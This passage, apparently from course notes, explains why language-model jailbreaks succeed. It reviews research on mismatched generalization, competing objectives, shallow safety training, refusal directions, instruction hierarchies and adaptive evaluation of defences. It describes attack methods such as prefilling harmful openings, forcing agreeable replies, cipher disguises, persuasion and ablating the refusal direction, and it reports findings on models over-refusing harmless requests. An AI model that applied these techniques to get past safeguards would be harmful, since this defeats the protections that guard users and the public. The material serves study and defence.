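| Requests and reasoning translated | 82.6% |

English examples alone closed a good part of the gap, so safety training carries over to some extent. Translating the requests helped a lot more. The project's main result is that translating the reasoning also helps, but on this test it added only about two points, measured on one model with an automated judge. Safety in English often improved too, which suggests that varied examples make a model less likely to learn a narrow rule.

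Larger models seem to need less of this help. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) used training data in 12 European languages and found that models such as Llama 70B stayed safe with little loss of performance, while smaller ones struggled. These languages are a fairly easy case, however. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

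### Reasoning over a written policy

A model that sees only requests and refusals has to guess the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule itself:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a request along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply.
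3. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out the poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that the second model scores highly against the policy.

This comes close to the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for, because the model checks a request with the same abilities it uses to understand it. In 2023 they found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and guessed that its successor might. In an example OpenAI published, o1, its first reasoning model, does decode a ROT13 request, but it also works out that the user is trying to get round the policy and refuses.

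OpenAI chose that example. It also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, added that the test used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason about a policy, so new ones aimed at the reasoning might work better.

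In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training two versions of the same model on the same requests. They did this for two sizes of Llama 3.1, using 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One version learned to refuse the harmful requests directly. The other learned to reason step by step, score the safety of its own reasoning and then refuse. The researchers tested both versions on plain requests and on four kinds of attack missing from the training data. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

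| Test | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Popular jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretending to share a secret code | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Asking about the past | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The models trained on refusals alone are good evidence for mismatched generalization. They handled plain requests well and failed on nearly everything else. More examples didn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and added harmless ones, the small model got better at plain requests but worse on the popular jailbreak prompts (from 31.5% to 45.5%). The larger model also did worse than the smaller one on the two attacks with elaborate set-ups, perhaps because it was better at following them. This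 resembles the Base64 result, except that here both models had the same training data, although the team adjusted fewer of the larger model's weights.

Reasoning helped against every attack, even though the guidelines in this experiment explained how to reason and contained no detailed safety policy, but what the guidelines covered still mattered. PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes the prompts, succeeded on 58% of requests to the larger reasoning model, often by inventing a role or scenario. Adding a guideline about such roles to the prompt cut that rate to 4%. For the model trained only to refuse, the same guideline reduced the rate only from 94% to 84%.

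Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-trained models already had the knowledge they needed, because sampling many replies to the same attack usually turned up a safe one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that refuses 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries, whether or not it understands the request.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that reasoning about policies generalizes well. After training on 5,000 examples, a model's safety rate rose from 76% to 96% on requests like those in the training data, and from 31% to about 86% on requests of a different kind.

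The best evidence on the other side comes from *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models on 500 examples and compared direct refusals, reasoning over detailed rules, and reasoning over simple rules with worked cases. On Deepthought-8B, one of the two, a persuasion attack succeeded on 48.7% of requests before training. Training on direct refusals cut this to 6.1%, training with worked cases to 31.1%, and training on detailed rules to 39.7%. Worked cases beat detailed rules against every attack on both models. Jin and colleagues think a long list of rules leads a model to match requests against the list and miss harms that aren't on it. If so, a written policy can have the same problem as a set of examples, because it also covers only what its writers thought of.

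They used far fewer training examples than Wang and colleagues (500 compared with 35,000), and small models may not reason well enough to benefit from detailed rules. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning may also leave some of its earlier behavior in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. The internal activity behind the small models' unsafe replies still resembled that of the original model before this training. When they sampled eight replies and kept the one least like the original model's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

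Reasoning about safety probably generalizes further than refusals alone, but this depends on how capable the model is and how developers train it.

### Refusing too much

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, direct refusals worked well against attacks but also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Claude v1.3 had a similar problem in 2023, when it refused even a harmless control request under the role-play prompts. Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse harmful role-play, but Claude seems to have learned something closer to refusing anything that looked like those prompts.

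Refusing harmless requests is the same failure in the other direction. Safety training gives a model examples of harmful and harmless requests, and the model can learn a distinction that fits those examples but is wrong for other requests. It then answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. Jin and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to eliminate jobs at their company. A model that reads the safety rules first may focus on the word "eliminate".

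A test that reports only attack success can therefore give a good score to a model that refuses many harmless requests. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models with and without 100 harmless examples. Without them, attacks succeeded 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. With them, the models refused far fewer harmless requests, but attacks succeeded 4.0% to 7.3% of the time. Most users would surely prefer the models trained with the harmless examples.

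Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw an extreme case in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they trained a model with reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone. Refusing always earned the reward, so the model stopped reasoning and refused harmless requests too. They fixed this by mixing in harmless requests, including some that merely sound harmful, and rewarding helpful answers to those. The resulting model wrote about 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech, which are easy to judge, and about 457 on requests for advice that it might not be qualified to give. It has 1.5 billion weights, but it balanced safety and helpfulness better than a defended Llama model with 8 billion.

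Kim and colleagues also separated the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate written reasoning did worse overall than one trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, and a model that combined reasoning with reinforcement learning did best. Imitation, like direct refusal training, seems to make a model rely too heavily on its training examples.

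According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to refuse harmful requests, but later trained GPT-5 Thinking based on whether its replies were safe. This may make disguised requests less of a problem, because disguising a request doesn't make a harmful answer safe.

### Does the hypothesis predict anything?

A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself show that safety training failed to cover that kind of input. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports an attack that combined several known techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model whose training includes reasoning over a policy. Success rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with a combination, which the paper calls empirical support for mismatched generalization. The sample is small, since these percentages correspond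 to one and five of seven categories of harm. One of the techniques also presents the request as educational, which the paper lists elsewhere as a typical way to exploit competing objectives. The result shows that defences against single techniques may not hold against combinations, but it could be explained by either mismatched generalization or competing objectives.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to make the categories more precise. They use mismatched generalization for inputs that the safety data leaves out. They add a category called lack of robustness for harmful inputs that the data covers too thinly, and another for attacks that combine several weaknesses. The distinction is clear in principle, but applying it requires knowing what is in the safety data, which the developers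 of the largest commercial models don't publish.

The hypothesis is more convincing when researchers know the training data and make the prediction before seeing the results. Al Sahili knew that the original safety examples were all in English, so the hypothesis predicted that safety would be weaker in other languages and would improve once the examples were translated. It did improve, and a lack of improvement would have counted against the hypothesis. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also listed translation as a disguise that should work, and the refusal rates in Swahili and Khmer support their prediction.

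The hypothesis is much less useful for predicting how large a gap will be. No one could have used it to predict that GPT-4 would refuse two thirds of Base64 requests, or that o1 would decode a cipher and then refuse, because both results depend on how broad a rule the model learned.

Persuasive attacks are the hardest to explain by mismatched generalization. The persuasive requests that worked 92% of the time on the smaller refusal-trained Llama were in ordinary English, the language of its safety training, with no code or unusual format. If we said that safety training had never covered persuasive English, we could call any successful attack mismatched generalization for the same reason. A simpler explanation is that the model had also learned to be helpful to people who give good reasons.

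## Competing objectives in refusal

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives can conflict, and an attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation or would break an instruction. Wei and colleagues called this competing objectives and proposed it, along with mismatched generalization, to explain why jailbreaks work. For example, a model that has learned both to help people who explain what they need and to refuse to assist with harm may answer a harmful request when someone gives good reasons for it.

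Suppose a chatbot is guarding a secret word and a student tells it to start every reply with "Of course!". That instruction is harmless by itself, and the model was trained to follow harmless instructions. But people rarely write "Of course!" and then refuse, so once the reply has started that way, the model's pretraining makes it more likely to reveal the word.

### What the training objective rewards

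The conflict is easiest to see in the reinforcement learning stage of instruction training. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a copy of the language model from just before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as π gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under π_ref, and β sets how much weight the divergence gets.

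Developers include the penalty to keep the language model's replies similar to those the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only for such replies. The penalty also stops the language model from giving the same few high-scoring replies to every prompt.

The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each reply's new probability is the reference model's probability for it, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

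Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, refusing scores 5 points higher, and β is 1. The reward then multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁵, or about 148. If the two replies are equally likely under the reference model, the probability of compliance is 1/(1 + 148), or about 0.7%. If the prompt makes compliance 999 times as likely as refusal under the reference model, that probability rises to 999/(999 + 148), or about 87%, even though refusing still scores 5 points higher.

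To get compliance on the second prompt back down to 0.7%, the developer would need a reward advantage of about 11.9. Halving β would also reduce compliance, to about 4%, but it would let the model drift further from the reference model on everything else.

The example explains how the context can outweigh a fixed preference for refusing, but it is too idealized to predict a particular chatbot's compliance rate. A real model can write countless replies, and a reward model might score a refusal differently when the prompt is strange. The reference model has usually had some instruction training, so it may refuse many requests even without the reward. Most importantly, the formula describes a perfect optimum for every prompt, while real training only approximates it on the prompts it uses.

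### Small changes of wording

Wei and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the content of an added instruction while keeping its form. One attack told the model to begin agreeably, and its control told the model to begin with a neutral greeting. Another attack gave the model rules that discouraged the usual language of refusal, and its control inverted those rules. The table gives the share of their 32 harmful requests that each model answered.

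| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules discouraging refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |

The controls rule out the possibility that any extra instruction would distract the model. On GPT-4, the two openings differ by seven requests to two, which could be partly luck. The difference between the two sets of rules, eight to none, is more convincing. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the agreeable opening failed completely on Claude, although Claude did answer 25% of the requests when told to use only short words. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to refuse in formal, professional language, which a rule about style can make unlikely.

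Attacks of this kind still worked on some newer models two years later. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested 35 attack methods on five small open models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025). Dictating the opening of the model's reply was the most successful method on two of them, a Llama model, where it worked on 14% of requests, and a Qwen model, where it worked on over 60%.

### Safety training that is only a few tokens deep

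The opening of a reply matters so much because training can make a harmful reply very unlikely just by making its first token unlikely, without changing the probabilities of the later tokens. If something then gets the model past the first few tokens, little stops it from completing the harmful reply.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had largely changed only the first few tokens of the answers given by models of the time. They compared the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which had not had instruction or safety training. When the models were given harmful requests and the text of harmful answers, the chat and base models' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens of the answers and much less after that.

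Even a model with no safety training will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, because text that starts that way tends to continue as a refusal. In one experiment, the Llama base model produced harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 requests, but only 2.1% when it was given the start of a refusal. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model to begin with a few stock phrases. The safety-trained Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

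Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time. Someone using an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the model's reply, but they can ask for a particular opening, as Wei and colleagues did. Zou and colleagues instead searched for adversarial suffixes that make an agreeable opening likely.

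Qi and colleagues offer a plausible account of why training doesn't teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then change course, so the model has no such examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would come next.

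The exact optimum of the objective above needn't be so shallow. If the reward model scores a reply that starts badly and then stops higher than one that continues, the formula makes stopping more likely at every point in the reply. Real training falls short because it rarely samples replies that start badly. Shallow safety is therefore partly a gap in training coverage, much like the gap between languages.

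To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off somewhere in the first 100 tokens and a refusal follows. They mixed these with ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its normal behaviour. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against the Llama chat model.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
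| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training made the Llama model's ordinary replies only slightly worse. Judges preferred them to an older OpenAI model's replies 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after. But the suffix attack still worked about half as often as before, so shallow training can't fully explain the attack's success.

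The early tokens of a reply also matter in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, six small updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the early tokens changed most. A training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values held the rate under 5% even after the full fine-tuning.

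Researchers still describe safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that the important decision comes early, but trains the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. This spreads the difference from the untrained model across the assessment, with a peak near the decision, so an attacker must overcome more than a stock phrase. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses an ability the model already has. When software interrupts a reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal activity at that marker clearly separates harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation improves further into the reply.

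### A direction for refusal

Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to see what happens before the first token. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction in this activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues later used the same calculation to compare languages.

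When they removed the part of the activity along this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga and described yoga as potentially dangerous. On tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, most of the models scored about the same after the direction was removed.

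This is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour changed with it. They also examined one adversarial suffix on the smallest model. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length hardly affected it. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

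That was one suffix on one model, however, and Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might represent refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. The difference matters because an attack that hides the harm from the model leaves no conflict between objectives, whereas if the model detects the harm and complies anyway, something else has outweighed it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

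*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal in a model's internal activity. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message. At the last token of the message, the model's activity clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model gave the wrong response. At the last formatting token, it clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

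To check that the two directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push would make the model refuse the request itself.

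Some jailbreaks greatly reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal fairly strong. This helps explain the persuasive requests that mismatched generalization explained poorly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads only the harmfulness signal, and it correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text, correctly classified 17.8%. In most of these cases, then, the Qwen2 model had represented the harm internally and complied anyway, which is consistent with the competing objectives hypothesis.

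Other attacks work differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

- Asking the model to play an unrestricted character left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed refusal.
- Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.
- PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the attack worked anyway.

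It is reasonable to read the first pattern as competing objectives and the second as mismatched generalization, but this reading doesn't work as a general test. The third pattern fits neither hypothesis well. And in the rarer languages, Aziz and colleagues found a harmfulness signal that was present but too weak, even though missing training data probably caused the problem.

Research on larger sets of attacks also finds a mixture. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, but the types that lowered it most were not the most successful. Kirch and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activity whether a jailbreak would work. On kinds of attack seen in training, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% of the time for three of the five models. On a kind left out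 of training, average accuracy was typically under 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. A defence that learns the internal signs of one kind of jailbreak may therefore miss other kinds.

The single direction is also a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

Chua and colleagues found that even when the prompt had suppressed the harmfulness signal, it came back while the model was writing its harmful reply. They used this finding in a defence that trains the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, both when it reads the prompt and while it writes the reply. The defence cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on each of two open models, without making either model refuse more harmless requests.

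### When an answer format displaces refusal

In these experiments, researchers could see the refusal signal fall but usually couldn't tell which competing goal had caused the drop. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying the goal in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, and asked two open models the same questions with and without the answer options. The models often refused when they had no options, but almost never when they were given options and told to reply with a letter. In the multiple-choice format, Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on questions it usually refused without options as on the others.

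The format instruction determined the outcome, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. In the Llama model, the multiple-choice version of a question produced about a third as much activity along the refusal direction as the open version, barely more than a harmless question did.

The researchers then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers changed very little.

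This is good causal evidence that following a format instruction can compete with refusing. The effect is small, though. A 5% chance of starting to refuse is far below the rate for the open questions, and the effect was even weaker in the other model, Qwen3 8B. The result also means that a model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is a poor guide to whether it would refuse in conversation.

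### Refusing harmless requests

If other objectives override refusal too often, a developer can strengthen the model's tendency to refuse, but the model may then refuse more harmless requests too, as happened with direct refusal training in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, which was to make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

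Making a model more likely to refuse in general is therefore a poor way to make it safer. The work on separate signals suggests that tying refusal more closely to recognised harm would work better. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activity at the end of the message usually still grouped the request with the harmless ones. In those cases, the model had the information it needed to answer correctly, but its decision to refuse didn't reflect it. Chua and colleagues' results also suggest that a closer tie between refusal and recognised harm can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

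### Ranked instructions

A different approach is to settle in advance which instruction should take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training models to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this skill, which determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, from following instructions well.

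OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user, then tool, where a tool message might be a web page that the model has retrieved. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th source's instructions allow, starting with the most trusted source. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

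In "Hack Your Grade", Bent's system prompt forbids the model from awarding an A. No reply can satisfy both this rule and a student's demand for an A, so the model should ignore the demand. A request for the mark in rhyme doesn't conflict with the rule, so the model should give the mark of 75 in rhyme.

Training this behavior is difficult because a model can learn to protect passwords by refusing whenever one comes up. It would then score perfectly on a secret-word task but be useless elsewhere. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in which the password was not confidential and refusing counted as a failure. An attacking model wrote conflicting messages while GPT-5-Mini trained against it, and a short program graded each reply instead of a judge that could be persuaded.

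With this training, the model's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against human attackers who could adjust their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On password tests based on Gandalf, the model scored 98% or 99% even before the training, so students would find it much harder to attack than the models in most classroom games. Its success on the harmless password tasks rose from 79% to 100%, but stayed about the same on a similar test from another source. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against o1 fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

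Ranking messages by trust settles conflicts between them, but a rule learned in safety training isn't a message, so the ranking doesn't cover it. Developers can bring the rule into the ranking by writing the safety policy into the system prompt. A jailbreak then becomes a conflict between a trusted instruction and a less trusted one, which the model has been trained to resolve. When Guo and colleagues put the policy in the system prompt, the new training reduced unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against a much stronger automated attacker, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) still call robustness "far from solved" in *GPT-Red*.

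### Replies that help safely

Refusing and complying needn't be the only options. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes OpenAI's method for teaching a model to choose among three: answer fully, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. A safe reply that gives the user something useful earns the most.

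The older method relied on judging the user's intent, which made it sensitive to wording. OpenAI gives the example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks remotely. Its refusal-trained model o3 answered the request worded in neutral engineering language and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts based on real ChatGPT use. The new method made replies safer when a request could have a good or a bad purpose, and left them about as safe when the purpose was clear. It also made the remaining failures less severe. OpenAI was testing its own model, but this comparison isolates the effect of the training much better than comparing o3 with GPT-5 does.

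The earlier formula suggests why a third option, a safe partial answer, might help against jailbreaks. As an invented example, suppose a prompt leads the reference model to give a harmful answer 90% of the time, a safe partial answer 9.9% and a refusal 0.1%. If both safe replies have a reward advantage of 5 and β is 1, the probability of the harmful answer falls to about 6%. It was 87% on a similar prompt where refusal was the only safe reply. A helpful, safe reply can also follow "Of course!" much more naturally than a refusal can, so dictating the opening should give an attacker less of an advantage.

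Other researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Is the conflict inherent?

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not remove the conflict, because the training objective probably causes it. GPT-4's training built on that of InstructGPT, whose objective penalised divergence from an earlier model and rewarded predicting pretraining text. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to build human values into training from pretraining onwards. This would change π_ref in the formula, making even the reference model less likely to comply.

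The argument holds for that objective if β is above zero and rewards are finite, because a sufficiently lopsided context can then outweigh any fixed preference for refusing. But such a context might not exist, or might be very hard to find. With β at 1 and a reward advantage of 20 for refusing, the prompt would have to favor compliance by about 485 million to one to offset that advantage and make the two responses equally likely.

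Developers can also choose which prompts the penalty covers. In the standard objective it applies to every prompt, so it pulls the model towards the reference model's replies even when the request is plainly harmful. Qi and colleagues held their model to its earlier behaviour only on ordinary instructions, and Chua and colleagues applied their divergence penalty only to harmless prompts. Neither method rewards compliance with a harmful request, though training on harmless prompts could still affect how the model answers harmful ones, because the same weights handle both. Even so, after a short course of extra training, supplying the start of a harmful answer worked less than 5% of the time, down from over half. Much of the weakness that Wei and colleagues exploited therefore seems to come from how developers trained those models.

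The conflict over ambiguous requests is harder to remove. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words, and a model given only those words has to treat them alike. Refusing fails the locksmith, but a full answer also helps the burglar. General guidance may be enough for the locksmith, but for some questions the locksmith needs the same detail the burglar wants.

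## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

In some courses students also defend. Everyone in the IIT Madras tournament wrote a defence as well as an attack, and the Harvard class had a blue team. A defence that stops old attacks can still fail against someone who has read it. For example, a student might write a rule against the messages that got the secret word out of last week's chatbot and confirm that they all now fail, but a classmate who reads the rule can get the word within five minutes.

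The student had tested the rule only on attacks that people wrote before it existed, but real attackers can write theirs afterwards.

### How a fixed test set flatters a filter

Suppose the secret word is "lantern" and the defence is a keyword filter, which withholds any reply containing those seven letters in a row. The student tests it on 100 messages that got the word from the undefended chatbot. In 96 cases the chatbot wrote the word normally, and in four it put spaces between the letters. The filter therefore cuts the attack success rate (here the share of messages that get the word) from 100% to 4%. When the student makes the filter ignore spaces, the rate drops to 0%.

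In nearly all the old messages, attackers asked for the word in its normal spelling because nothing stopped that from working. With the filter in place, they have a reason to ask for something else, such as the word backwards, its French translation or a riddle about it. The four odd messages were a better guide to future attacks than the other 96. The student also adjusted the filter to fit the same messages later used to test it, so the 0% is even weaker evidence of how well the filter works than the 4% was.

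An adaptive evaluation tests a defence with attacks that people or programs design or adjust for that defence. Let A be all the attacks that the threat model allows, T a fixed test set drawn from A, and s(a, D) the success rate of attack a against defence D. Then

fixed test = average of s(a, D) over the attacks a in T

adaptive evaluation ≈ maximum of s(a, D) over the attacks a in A

The average over T can't be higher than the maximum over A, and is usually far lower. Nobody can search all of A, so an adaptive evaluation also underestimates the best attack, but by less if the attackers are good. According to Cakar's notes on the Harvard lecture, Barak told the class that any attack result is only a lower bound on what is possible.

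Adaptive attackers normally know how the defence works, because security engineers have learned not to rely on secret designs. Barak quoted a US National Security Agency official who advised assuming that the first copy of any device goes to the Kremlin. The evaluation should also include harmless requests, to catch a defence that refuses too many of them.

### Nine image defences

Researchers who worked on image classifiers made the same mistake as the student. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on missing or misleading gradients, which kept attacks such as projected gradient descent from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye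 and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's limits on the attacker.

Their method is easiest to see with a defence g that rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the picture to the classifier f. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But the rounded picture still looks much like the original. The attacker can therefore run the picture through the real defence and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that the rounding did nothing:

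gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the rounded picture g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but after many steps it still finds an adversarial example. If a defence alters the picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations.

Without added adversarial training, the six defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The two defences with working gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, the network from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, close to the 45.8% they had reported, so at least one of the nine papers had tested its defence properly.

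Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation has gone wrong, which students can check for in their own work. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single big step. An attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed. If any of these expectations isn't met, the student probably has a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

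### The same mistake with language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used old lists of attacks or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

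The 12 defences covered the main ideas of the time. For two that added or rearranged text in the prompt, attack success rates were as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark but above 95% when the attacks adapted. Against a model trained on examples of prompt injection, attack success rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence relied on a test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy added only a little protection.

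The attacks used an existing method, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. On the scenarios where the team compared the two, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every one. With images, by contrast, simple programs had long done better than people.

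Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Their figures therefore don't show how much a defence would slow down an ordinary attacker, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated ones. The figures also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But they show that the original near-zero results were poor evidence of robustness. Adapting one attack isn't always enough to find a defence's weakness. SmoothLLM held up against an adapted suffix attack but did much worse against PAIR's plain English prompts.

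### What counts as secure

Carlini, who worked on both of these studies, gave a guest lecture to Barak's Harvard class on 18 September 2025. One slide compared what three fields mean by "secure" and "broken":

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2³² | 2²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2¹ | 2⁰ |

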